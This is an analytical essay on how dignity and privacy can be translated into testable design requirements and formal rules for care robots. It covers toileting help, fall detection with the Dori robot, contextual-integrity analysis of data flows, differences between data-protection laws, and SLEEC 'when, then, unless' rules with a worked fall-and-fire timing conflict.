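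Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe conclude that people can reasonably disagree about what lifting is. One patient sees it as transport and would rather use a machine than wait for a nurse, while another values it as a moment with somebody who cares. They would mostly let patients decide, with more limits in a nursing home than at home. But care homes will be under economic pressure to use the robots they have bought, so someone has to make sure that patients can still choose a human. If they can't, we can't infer anything about a patient's dignity from her "preference" for the robot.

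### From a value to a testable requirement

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology in Delft, arranges values, norms and design requirements in a "values hierarchy". In *Design for values* (2024), he says that designers must decide what they mean by a value before they translate it into norms.

How a team defines dignity affects how it designs the robot. If dignity in the bathroom means not being exposed, the team will work on curtains and towels. If it means control over one's own body, they'll work on consent and a way for the person to stop the robot. If it means not being handled like an object, the robot has to speak to the person as well as move her.

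Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up, by taking an existing requirement and asking what purpose it serves. For example, a specification might require the robot to finish a wash within six minutes. If the reason is that the care home wants one robot to wash ten residents before breakfast, the requirement is meant to improve efficiency, and the team should check whether it makes residents feel hurried.

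Values will conflict, and Van de Poel lists four ways of dealing with this: put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum that the design must reach for each value, specify one of the values differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. For dignity, a common scale is the least attractive option, because it would allow a design to humiliate someone if it saved enough time. Where people disagree, he describes a method that identifies "flows", features that almost everybody wants and the designer should usually include, and "dams", features that some people strongly oppose and the designer should avoid.

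He also warns that negotiation tends to favour the powerful. In a care home, residents are usually the least powerful people at the table.

### Starting from a care practice

Aimee van Wynsberghe's version, care-centred value sensitive design, begins with something carers already do. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* quotes her definition of a care practice, which covers the attitudes, actions and interactions in a care setting that together bring about care values. She takes these values from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four stages and gives each a value: attentiveness for noticing a need, responsibility for taking it on, competence for meeting it, and responsiveness for how the person receives the care. In van Wynsberghe's scheme, responsiveness becomes reciprocity. The designer describes the setting, the practice,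 the people involved and the type of robot, then works out how each value appears in the practice.

This starting point helps identify actions that nobody would list as tasks. In van Wynsberghe's example, a nurse puts dignity and privacy into practice by drawing the curtain before a bed bath, a step that the specification "wash the patient" omits.

Her best-known design is a hypothetical robot, the "wee-bot", for a children's cancer ward. Nurses there have to collect urine to test for toxins from chemotherapy, which can pass through the skin and harm them if they don't have time to put on protective clothing. The robot travels to the room by itself but waits for a nurse to confirm that she is there. It then enters the bathroom and takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, never from the child's body. When it comes out, it checks again that the nurse is present and tells her it has the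 sample. She decides whether it takes the sample to the laboratory or does the analysis itself. The robot does the dangerous part, but the nurse still sees the child and remains responsible for the result.

The confirmation step is clever because it turns "the nurse stays responsible" into something software can check. It is unknown whether van Wynsberghe's method generally leads to better robots. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports no known empirical study that had followed her method, despite wide praise for her work.

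### What people in one nursing home wanted

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people in a nursing home which values a robot should have. Their planned robot would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and take them there. They held interviews and two focus groups with a total of 23 people: five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. For each of the robot's tasks, interviewees picked the three most important of 14 values printed on cards, and they could bring up others.

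Of the 22 values on the study's final list, participants mentioned competence most, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Dignity is not on the list, but its absence means little because the cards used in the study didn't include it. The details participants gave are more informative than the ranking, and many of them concern dignity without mentioning it. Participants wanted the robot to stay calm, keep to the resident's walking speed and signal before overtaking someone in the corridor.

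One resident thought the robot could just knock, explain why it had come and enter. Another said it should not come in without permission. If designers treat the second answer as a value dam, an objection strong enough to respect even if few people share it, the robot should wait outside by default until the resident says yes. Residents who don't mind it coming in can turn this off.

All groups agreed that a resident may refuse therapy. But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting the refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Two relatives thought that a robot should politely show some authority. Van de Poel's warning applies here, since the people who want the robot to push residents are not residents themselves. Trying once more, and giving a reason, seems compatible with dignity. Authority is harder to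 defend in a machine that can't determine whether the resident is tired, frightened or bored by the exercises.

Twenty-three people in one home are too few to show how important each value is, and walking someone to therapy is much less intimate than washing them. But knocking, waiting and matching a person's pace also apply quite directly in the bathroom.

### Helping someone use the toilet

For example, an 81-year-old woman in a care home might have a weak left side since a stroke and need help to get from her wheelchair to the toilet, clean herself and dress. The home has a robot that can steady and clean her. The robot's designers understand dignity as control over her own body and protection from exposure. They might write constraints like those below. The numbers are invented, and the home would have to agree on the real ones with its residents.

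| Question | Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is present? | She chooses who helps her. | The robot offers a human carer each time. It starts only with the door shut and after a carer has confirmed being less than a minute away. | In 50 trials, a request for a carer always leads to a call and never to a touch. |
| What does it announce? | Nothing touches her without warning. | Before each touch, it names the place and the purpose and waits for a yes. Silence counts as no. | Reviewers find no touch on video of actors that lacks a warning and a yes. |
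| Who sets the pace? | Nobody hurries her. | Each step waits for her word or a button. The robot prompts at most once in five minutes. | It stays patient with test users who pause for ten minutes. |
| What stays covered? | It exposes only what the task needs. | It moves her clothing last before she sits and first after she stands. A towel covers her lap in between. | Observers time how long she is uncovered, and compare the time with a good nurse's. |
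| How does she stop it? | She can end the help at any moment. | It reacts within half a second to "stop", to a button under her right hand, or to a push against its arm. | It reacts to all three signals at every stage of the task. |

The last row is hard to satisfy because a robot that freezes when she says "stop" while half standing could leave her hanging from its arms. The robot has to withdraw if she is seated and lower her to the nearest seat if she isn't, while briefly telling her what is happening. The AIREC prototype could not meet this requirement because it replayed its movements without adjusting to what it sensed.

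The shut door conflicts with her safety, because she may slide off the seat where nobody can see her. Leaving it half open would be a poor compromise, since people in the corridor could see in and she could still fall. Pressure sensors in the seat and the grab rail would be a better answer, of the kind van de Poel calls innovation. They could detect that she has slipped and alert the carer, who then knocks and goes in.

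Announcements can defeat their own purpose. After hearing "I am now going to touch your left thigh" for two hundred mornings, the patient may feel like a parcel. The norm was that nothing should surprise her, so a short tone might be enough once she knows the routine. She should be able to shorten the warnings herself and bring them back on a bad day. If the stroke has affected her speech, staff also have to arrange with her beforehand a way to say yes without speaking.

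The hardest case is a refusal that leaves the resident worse off. Suppose that one evening she is confused, has wet herself and says no to everything. If the robot leaves, she sits in urine, which damages her skin and which she would have found degrading that morning. Cleaning her by force would degrade her now. The robot should instead move back, make sure she is covered and fetch a carer who knows her, which works only if the home has such a carer on duty in the evening.

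A robot could pass every test in the table in a laboratory while residents still dread going to the bathroom. Van de Poel would also test whether a prototype, when used properly, achieves the value it was meant to serve. After a month, someone who works for neither the home nor the manufacturer could ask residents whether they want to keep the robot, and check whether they have started drinking less to avoid the robot.

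### A formula for the right amount of help

Two American research groups have tried to include dignity in a robot's own calculations. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen's paper in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) models autonomy, one part of dignity, for a robot that helps an older person sort pills into a weekly grid. Following an idea from occupational therapy, the robot should give only as much help as the person needs, because too much makes people dependent and too little leaves them lost.

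The robot estimates the person's need from her progress, the time since she last got anywhere, her recent need, and signals such as a request or a confused look at the robot. Designers give each possible action a level of assistance, following a therapy manual with nine levels from verbal support (1) to complete assistance (9). The robot then chooses the action *a* that minimises

|need(*p*) − assistance(*a*)|

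for the person *p*. (The published formula lacks the absolute-value bars. Taken literally, it would make the robot pick the most help every time, because subtracting 9 gives the lowest result. The surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

After a first misplaced pill, the robot might put her need at 2 and tell her that it thinks she made a mistake. If she hesitates and looks at it, the estimate rises to 3, and the robot suggests moving the blue pill. A second formula scores how well the choice preserves her autonomy:

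autonomy(*p*) = (*c* − |need(*p*) − assistance(*a*)|) / *c*

Here *c* is the largest possible gap, 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. If a person needs help at level 3 and the robot gives help at level 3, the score is (8 − 0)/8 = 1. If the robot took over completely, at level 9, the score would fall to (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25.

Wilson and Tickle-Degnen call the model a first step and report no test of it. It is a sensible rule for graded help, and an engineer could implement it. But it has a serious flaw as a measure of autonomy, because the robot calculates the score from its own estimate of her need. If it wrongly estimates that she needs complete assistance and provides it, the score is still 1, the maximum.

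The model also has no input for a request to be left alone. The woman can signal that she wants more help, but if she is struggling and would rather continue unaided, the robot registers her struggle as a rising need. The model penalizes too much help exactly as much as too little. With a need of 5, help levels 3 and 7 both score 0.75, although many people would much rather have too little help than too much when somebody is cleaning them.

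### A governor for conversations

The other attempt concerns people with Parkinson's disease. Some of them lose control of their facial muscles, so their faces look blank whatever they feel. Carers misread them, which harms their relationship. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes software for a robot that attends sessions between patient and carer and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk. They adapted the software from a "governor" that Ronald Arkin's laboratory had designed to keep military robots from using lethal force unlawfully.

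The software takes data from microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat, along with risks from the patient's medical record. It turns these into true-or-false statements and compares them with six rules. The rule against yelling uses the patient's average loudness in the first minutes of the session as a baseline. The paper doesn't fix how far above it the patient may go, or for how long. If the baseline is 60 decibels and the designers allow an extra 15 for up to five seconds, the rule applies once the patient has been louder than 75 decibels for more than five seconds. Four other rules cover repeated foul language, interruptions, long silence and leaving the seat, and the sixth covers any danger to the patient or carer.

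When several rules apply, the software ranks them in an order set by an expert, with safety first. It picks a spoken line at random from those for the highest-ranked rule and adds gestures the robot can make at the same time. An angry patient might hear "Let's calm down now" as the robot turns its head towards him. If the problem continues, the software drops that response and tries another.

An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and told Shim and Arkin to change the responses so that they did not blame patients. According to the project page *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the team later put the system on a humanoid robot, filmed acted scenes and interviewed people aged 60 or over about them. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports that these viewers found the safety intervention the most appropriate. They were less happy that the robot always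 addressed the patient instead of the carer.

Five of the six rules concern only the patient's behaviour, although the project aimed to stop carers from stigmatising patients. A carer who talks as if the patient weren't there, but in a pleasant voice, breaks none of the rules. Parkinson's itself may trigger the rule about silence, since it often makes people's voices soft. The rule about leaving the seat treats walking out as a violation, though for some patients it may be the most dignified option left.

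Another of the laboratory's components, the "ethical adaptor", comes closer to addressing the problem. It compares the patient's shame with the carer's empathy, and when the empathy falls short, the robot responds with body language. But the robot must first detect shame in someone whose face no longer shows it, which is what the carers struggled to do. Yelling is far easier to measure, which probably explains why so many of the rules are about angry patients.

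### What the translation loses

Jonathan Mann, a physician who wrote about health and human rights, collected everyday violations of dignity. *A human right to assisted dying?* lists his examples, which include doctors who fail to make eye contact. A robot can meet a requirement for eye contact by pointing its head at the patient, as Shim and Arkin's does. But patients mind a doctor's averted eyes because they suggest that the doctor isn't thinking about them, and a robot can meet the requirement without thinking about the patient. Similarly, a nurse draws the curtain because she has imagined being the person in the bed, but a robot can draw it without imagining that.

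A hierarchy of requirements can also hide the decision it takes for granted. Delft Design for Values (2018) discusses one of van de Poel's own examples, housing for chickens. European law translates the welfare of caged hens into at least 750 square centimetres per bird, with a nest, a perch and litter. Even if a farmer complies in full, we can still question whether people who cared about hens would keep them in cages. Similarly, the table for the toilet robot has no row for whether the home should have hired another carer. Designers can add one by listing "do not build it" as their first option, though a company that sells robots has little reason to choose it.

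Design requirements cover only what someone anticipated. A good nurse who helps a woman in the bathroom may notice a bruise, or that she is more afraid of falling than last week, or that she has stopped mentioning her sister. Engineers could add a bruise detector, but they can't add a detector for everything that might matter, and some of these observations are possible only because the nurse and the woman have known each other for a year.

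The loss is greatest in what Jacobson calls dignity-in-relation. Every morning the robot could warn the woman, cover her, wait for her and stop when she says so, and she could still conclude from the empty room that nobody wants to look after her. The home would have to include a minimum amount of human company in its staffing plan, which the robot's designers don't write.

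## Turning privacy into rules for sensing, storing and telling

Privacy is easier to test than dignity because an inspector can check whether a camera was on at a given time, whether a recording still exists and who received a message, without finding out how anyone felt. Somebody still has to decide which recordings and messages are acceptable. A robot can also violate a patient's privacy without recording anything, for example by opening the curtains while he is undressed.

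*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a man called Mr A, who has nearly fallen twice recently. He leaves the bathroom door open so that his care robot can watch him, but he does not want it to watch him undress. Suppose he also lives alone, has a daughter in the next town and attends a clinic for his blood pressure. The robot then serves Mr A, his daughter and the clinic, who may want different things from the same sensors.

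### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy means information flows in ways that fit its social setting, which she calls contextual integrity. Mr A keeps his privacy when he tells his doctor about his bladder, but loses it if the doctor tells his neighbour. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider describe a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the condition under which it passes, such as consent or an emergency. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

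The designer compares each flow with the norms of the setting. A flow may fit them, break one, or have no norm that covers it. For Mr A's robot, the comparison might look like this:

| Information | Recipient | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He missed a blood-pressure tablet | Clinic | He agreed to such reports | Fits |
| He missed a blood-pressure tablet | Daughter | Nobody asked him | Breaks medical confidentiality |
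| He is on the floor and does not answer | Daughter and ambulance | Emergency | Fits |
| He sounds lonely | Clinic | Nobody asked him | No settled norm |

When a flow of information breaks a norm, or no norm covers it, the designer has to weigh who gains and loses, which moral principles apply and what the setting is for. Home robots produce many such flows. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) asks which norms hold when care moves from hospital to home. Mr A expects a nurse on a ward to write down how he slept, but he probably doesn't expect anyone to do that when he sleeps in his own bedroom.

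As Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set it out, the analysis ends once a flow of information fits the norms, which is a weakness when norms differ between countries. Where it is customary to tell a son his mother's diagnosis before she hears it, a robot that did so would pass without anyone asking whether the custom is fair to her.

Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that relying on consent assumes people can understand everything relevant when they agree. A consent form may seem simpler, but Mr A can't know when he signs it what next year's software will infer from his walk.

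### What the robot senses

The simplest constraint is a map of rooms where the camera stays off. Engineers can test it by driving the robot past the bathroom a hundred times and checking that it captured no images inside.

A robot that has no sensor in the bathroom will miss falls there. TU Eindhoven's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home* includes the opposing view that it is better to be filmed naked in the bath than to lie there unconscious and unnoticed. But designers could use a pressure-sensitive floor instead of a camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of Mr A's falls happen in the bathroom and that a camera detects 90% of falls wherever it is on. With no sensor in the bathroom, the robot detects 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of all his falls. Adding a floor that detects 70% of bathroom falls would raise the total to 85%, and adding a camera there instead would raise it to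 90%. Mr A is the best person to answer the moral question of whether the extra five percentage points justify filming him undressed every day.

Low-detail sensors can also harm privacy. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2020) examines several dilemmas, including a robot that can see through walls. Such a sensor might show people only as blurred shapes, but it would still show that there were two in the bedroom, even with the door closed.

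Watching people has a downside even if nobody looks at the pictures. *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Embarrassing Situation Detection under Camera for Social Robot* cites research by Caine and colleagues in which monitoring made older adults change their behaviour. People may also overlook the privacy risks of robots. According to *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people and carers associated privacy problems with visual technologies but did not discuss privacy in relation to robots, though many robots carry cameras.

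### Dori, a robot with "ethical sensing"

Kim and colleagues built Dori, a wheeled robot that looks like a teddy bear, for frail older people in South Korea. It has a camera, a microphone, a laser scanner for navigation and a medication dispenser. To protect privacy, it reduces each camera image of a person to the coordinates of 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders, hips and knees.

The software compares each point with its average position over the previous four frames. A shift of more than about 5% of the image size counts as movement and triggers a second program, which fits a jointed 3D figure to the points and calculates its joint angles. When a test subject sat down and stood up, the hip angle went to about 70 degrees and back to zero. In a staged fall, it went from zero to −70 degrees. Users can set Dori to log only events, such as "fall" or "took medicine", and store no images.

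The technical test consisted of demonstrations like these. Kim and colleagues give no rate of missed falls or false alarms, and they left a home trial for later. The design is promising, but the demonstrations don't show how much the loss of detail reduces safety.

It also protects less than it seems to. The camera still takes full pictures before the software reduces them, so a faulty update could cause the full pictures to be saved. Dori also recognises faces. Its speech recognition and translation use online services from Google and Papago, so what Mr A says is probably sent outside the house, even if his picture isn't.

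The team also surveyed 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff about Mr A, on scales from 1 to 7. Care workers averaged 6.41 and medical staff 5.48 on whether fall detection matters more than dignity or privacy. Care workers averaged 3.82 and medical staff 5.28 on whether the robot should stop filming immediately when told to. The care workers were divided on filming, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points around an average close to the midpoint. This standard deviation is calculated by treating the paper's reported standard deviations as variances, because only then do they match its significance tests.

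Kim and colleagues based Dori's ethical settings on the care workers' answers because the robot takes over part of their job. If Mr A says "Turn off the camera", Dori explains why the camera is needed and asks again. It stops if he refuses a second time, but if it is carrying out a task for his carers, it may ask him to confirm up to three times before stopping. No older people took part in the survey, and the team assumed that they and their families have the same goals.

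That assumption removes the conflict that made Mr A's case a dilemma. A half-undressed man should not have to argue with the robot while its camera is still running. The robot should switch the camera off first and then explain what he is giving up, even though this means a few seconds without fall detection.

### What the robot works out

A robot can infer much more from its data than it needs to. A camera that detects falls could also estimate Mr A's mood, or how much he drinks. Designers can therefore write a list of permitted conclusions, such as "fallen" and "took tablet", and test that the software produces no others. However, the robot will then ignore slurred speech that might be an early sign of a stroke, unless the list includes it.

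The alternative is to let a general model judge what is private. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, using 12 models that interpret images, in simulated homes, offices and public places. In one scenario, a character hides pill bottles and says the children mustn't see them. Someone else then asks the robot to move everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model had to select the two actions that advanced the task without touching the secret item, and reject a third that did touch it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got this exactly right in 51% of such cases, compared with 14% for random guessing.

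Newer models may well do better. But the benchmark's text-based forerunner, from *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025), relies on American legal and social norms. A perfect score on it would therefore not show that a model suits a home in Osaka. A fixed list is safer for situations that designers can foresee, and a model's judgement could add caution in those they cannot.

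*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends processing data on the device where possible and turning it into events before anything leaves it. An engineer can check whether a robot does this by recording its network traffic for a week. However, a small computer in a robot may run a weaker fall detector than a data centre could.

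### What the robot keeps

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 1,082 adults, with an average age of 64, in June 2020 for *Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort* (2021). About 53% would probably or definitely want a companion robot to read their facial expressions, but only 15% were at least somewhat comfortable with it recording their conversations. Many people would apparently accept a robot that senses things about them only if it does not store them.

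Deletion times turn privacy into a rule for storing data. Mr A's robot might overwrite images after 30 seconds and delete its medication log after each clinic visit. A technician can check that the data has been deleted by searching the robot and its backups after the deadline.

However, once footage is deleted, a doctor can't use it to check whether Mr A hit his head, and any evidence that a carer handled him roughly is lost. A reasonable compromise is for a fall alarm to save the last half minute of footage on the robot for two weeks. Mr A can watch the clip and delete it during that time, but he should know that deleting it won't remove a copy already on his daughter's phone.

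A robot that does not store conversations is worse to talk to, because it will ask a resident again about the wife he mentioned yesterday. The people in the nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel studied still put privacy above personalised conversation, because they feared data breaches and did not trust the robot's abilities.

### Whom the robot tells

If a user keeps refusing medicine, Dori stops after three prompts and sends a record to the family and medical staff. This goes further than the people surveyed about Annie's refusal, who agreed on telling a doctor or a trusted person only when her condition would be severe.

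Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, asked 80 older adults who had used a voice assistant for three days how comfortable they would be with different uses of their data. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.50 for use by the assistant itself, 5.28 for sharing with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing with relatives or other care partners. These differences are small, and participants rated the assistant's use of their data a day later than the other two, when they had more experience of the assistant. The type of data mattered more than the recipient, with basic personal details averaging 5.89 and life memories 4.59. Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions that people can revise, so that someone could let the assistant use sleep data but keep that data out of reports to a daughter.

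The homebound older adults in *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services* wanted more control than that. They wanted the device to ask each time before it shared anything, because their preferences changed from day to day. They also worried that it would announce private matters in front of other people. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) treats such announcements as a separate problem from a robot collecting data about bystanders. Mr A's robot can wait until his neighbour has left before it mentions his bladder tablets.

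An unconscious man can't answer, so if the robot normally asks before telling anyone, he needs to agree to an exception in advance. A participant in *Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring* wanted family to know about serious problems, such as a breakdown after three weeks alone, but not about a day when the participant couldn't be bothered to go to the coffee shop. For Mr A, the rule might be that the robot calls his daughter if he is on the floor and hasn't answered for a minute, and otherwise tells her nothing without his consent. This would let him hide ten small falls until he breaks a hip. If he understands that risk, he is entitled to take it, but the clinic should explain it to him.

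### Visitors and patients who cannot consent

Mr A's permissions do not cover his neighbour or his cleaner. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined English-language privacy policies from major brands and found that when they mention bystanders, it is usually in obscure disclaimers that make the device's owner responsible. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found a similar lack of concern for bystanders in China. It recommends guest modes, face blurring and pauses in data collection during visits.

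*When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) discusses whether a household robot may presume the consent of people who never gave it. Perhaps it may with a neighbour who sees its recording light and stays for coffee. The cleaner is in a weaker position, because refusing could mean losing the job. So when anyone besides Mr A is in the room, the robot should by default stop recording sound and identifiable video and keep only fall detection on. This guest mode also protects a visitor who comes to cheat Mr A out of his savings, so he may want to be able to turn it off.

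Dementia raises a harder problem. *Inclusion of Older Adults in the Research and Design of Digital Technology* points out that monitoring can let people with dementia stay in their own homes but reduces their privacy, most of all with cameras they cannot turn off. Families may also want closer monitoring than the person does, according to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues.

If Mr A develops dementia, the choices he made while he understood them should guide whoever decides for him, but they can't settle everything. Suppose he agreed to a camera in the living room but now asks every evening, frightened, who is watching him. Even if his daughter has signed for the camera, he is still afraid, so the robot should treat his distress as a refusal, leave the room and rely on the floor sensor. His carers should then review whether he still needs the camera. He will be somewhat less safe on those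 evenings. If the only safe arrangement terrifies him, he needs a person there instead.

### One function under four legal systems

The European Union, Japan, China and the United States all protect health data, but give consent different roles. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or treatment by staff bound to secrecy. Japan generally requires consent to acquire sensitive data or pass personal data to third parties, according to One Asia's *Overview and Key Points of the Cabinet Decision on Amendments* (2026). China's Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for sensitive data, so agreeing to use the robot is not enough. The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that sells a robot directly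 to Mr A.

Some functions can have the same setting everywhere. Calling an ambulance for an unconscious man is one, because all four systems leave room for emergencies. A function that sends clips of Mr A's falls to another company, which uses them to train a better fall detector, needs different settings:

| Place | Setting for sending fall clips |
|---|---|
| EU | Off until he explicitly consents, unless a research exception applies |
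| Japan | Off until he consents, but a new exception may change this |
| China | Off until he consents to this use separately |
| United States | Depends on who supplied the robot and on the state; Washington, for example, requires consent |

The Japanese setting may change because parliament amended the law in July 2026, with effect within two years. The amendments add an exception for compiling statistics, and A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* describes easier data use for AI development as one of their aims. If training a fall detector falls under the exception, a company might no longer have to ask Mr A. PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that the reform also introduces fines, which apply to foreign companies serving people in Japan as well. One Asia describes the fine as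 equal to the financial benefit from a serious violation, whereas GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

European law may also change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 the member states agreed on a position that keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data but aims to streamline AI training. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

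A manufacturer could avoid these differences by leaving the function off everywhere until the user agrees, but that has a safety drawback too. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that researchers develop fall detectors using small collections of videos, which show staged falls and a limited range of people. Clips of real falls from people like Mr A would probably help the next person who falls. The company could ask him a few days after a fall, when he can watch the clip and see what he would be giving away, instead of having him tick a box on the day the robot arrives.

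## Writing norms as rules with exceptions and checking them

Mr A's robot must not tell his daughter anything without his consent, unless he is on the floor and hasn't answered for a minute. Most norms in care need an exception like that. Once a robot has a dozen such rules, an exception to one can stop it from doing what another requires, and the designers may not notice until the robot is in someone's home.

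SLEEC rules are the most developed method for writing down such norms and checking them in advance. They express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in the form "when, then, unless". The optional "unless" part, called a defeater, suspends or replaces the rule's normal response.

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They show how a single value can lead to norms of all five kinds. For dignity in adult care, their examples are addressing people by the title they prefer, keeping sensitive information confidential, letting people make their own tea, leaving doors open so they can move around, and helping them put on religious garments.

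### The curtain rule

The standard example is a rule for a care robot that can open the curtains. A group that might include users, carers, lawyers and ethicists writes the rule in rounds. They start with the obvious version, that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. Somebody points out that the user may be undressed, so the group adds an exception, or defeater, that the robot then leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. Somebody else worries about refusing a user in great distress, so the group adds another defeater, that the robot opens the curtains if she is undressed but highly distressed. The group stops when nobody raises a further concern.

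Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the finished rule into logic. Let *a* mean that she asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. Let *o* mean that the robot must open the curtains, *n* that it must not, and *s* that it must tell her why. The rule then becomes:

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

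Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so must the right". The translation is useful because "unless" leaves open what happens when the exception applies. In an example from Troquard and colleagues, Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, but she might still join remotely from Rome. Similarly, "open the curtains unless she is undressed" doesn't forbid the robot to open them when she is undressed. The rule has to specify that case separately.

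A good carer would probably hand the distressed woman a dressing gown and then open the curtains. The rule doesn't include that option because nobody in the example thought of it.

### Five stages

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, arrange the work in five stages:

1. Developers list the robot's capabilities: the events it can notice or cause, and the measures it can read, such as whether the user is busy.
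2. Users, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others agree on rules that refer only to those capabilities.
3. Software checks the rules for contradictions and gaps.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training and into guardrails, separate checks that can block or require an action while the robot runs.
5. Software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules.

If a stage fails and going back to an earlier one doesn't help, the developers should cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good outcome, since it keeps a robot that would violate people's norms out of their homes.

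Their example is a prototype robot from the ALMI project. It has wheels and an arm, helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for support if the person falls or a fire breaks out. The team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

Norms can add capabilities to such a robot as well as restrict it. A robot that only had to announce meals would need just a timer and a voice. Respect for the user's autonomy led to further capabilities, including checking whether he is busy and reminding him later. For falls, the stakeholders represented autonomy by assent, a person's expressed agreement, because speech recognition can detect a "yes". Like the translation of dignity into requirements for the toilet robot, this leaves out part of the principle. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that rules can capture only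 certain features of a principle.

### A fall and a fire

Two of the ALMI robot's rules concern emergencies. The one about fire looks like this in the rule language:

`when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

Under the rule about falls, a robot that detects a person on the floor must call emergency support within four minutes. The exception is that if the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

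Suppose a man slips while cooking and tells the robot not to call anyone. A minute later, the pan he left on the stove sets off the smoke alarm. The fire rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids one until minute four has passed, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the clash by shortening the ban to one minute. Their table of rules lists a four-minute ban, but in their explanation they describe a three-minute ban and say that an alarm at any time in the three minutes after the fall causes the clash.

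To recompute the timing, let the man fall and refuse help at minute 0, let the ban last *B* minutes, and let the alarm sound at minute *s*. The fire rule allows the robot to call at any time up to minute *s* + 2. If the robot hasn't called yet, it has no permitted moment left when that deadline falls within the ban:

0 ≤ *s* + 2 ≤ *B*

With a four-minute ban, an alarm after the fall causes a clash only if it sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at minute 2.5, the robot can wait until the ban ends at minute 4 and still call before the deadline at minute 4.5. A negative *s* means the alarm came before the fall.

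| Ban after a refusal | Alarms that cause a clash if the robot has not yet called |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes (table of rules) | From 2 minutes before the fall to 2 minutes after it |
| 3 minutes (explanation) | From 2 minutes before the fall to 1 minute after it |
| 1 minute (repair) | From 2 minutes before the fall to 1 minute before it |

The repair therefore works for alarms after the fall but not for every alarm before it. If the alarm sounds a minute and a half before the man falls, the robot's deadline comes half a minute after the fall, when the ban is still in force. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this problem, but the fire rule allows it to wait.

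The repair also creates a moral problem. The man's refusal now binds the robot for only one minute instead of four, after which no rule forbids the call. He may believe that he has refused help when he has only delayed it. Any ban shorter than two minutes would have prevented clashes with later alarms, so the repair shortens the ban more than necessary.

A better repair might be to split the call in two. The man refused help for his fall, and hadn't said anything about a fire. If the robot can call an ambulance and the fire service separately, the two rules no longer restrict the same action. His refusal can then keep its four minutes. (The firefighters would still find him on the floor.)

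### The unconscious patient

The fall rule has a worse fault, which doesn't depend on a fire. If the man is unconscious, he can't assent, so the defeater applies and the robot must not call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the system can never call for him. Strictly speaking, the ban ends after four minutes, but no rule requires a call after that, so he could lie there until somebody visits.

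Their repair makes the defeater depend on whether the person is responsive. With both repairs, the rule is:

*When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent; in that case, do not call for 1 minute.*

The robot now needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to check for a reply.

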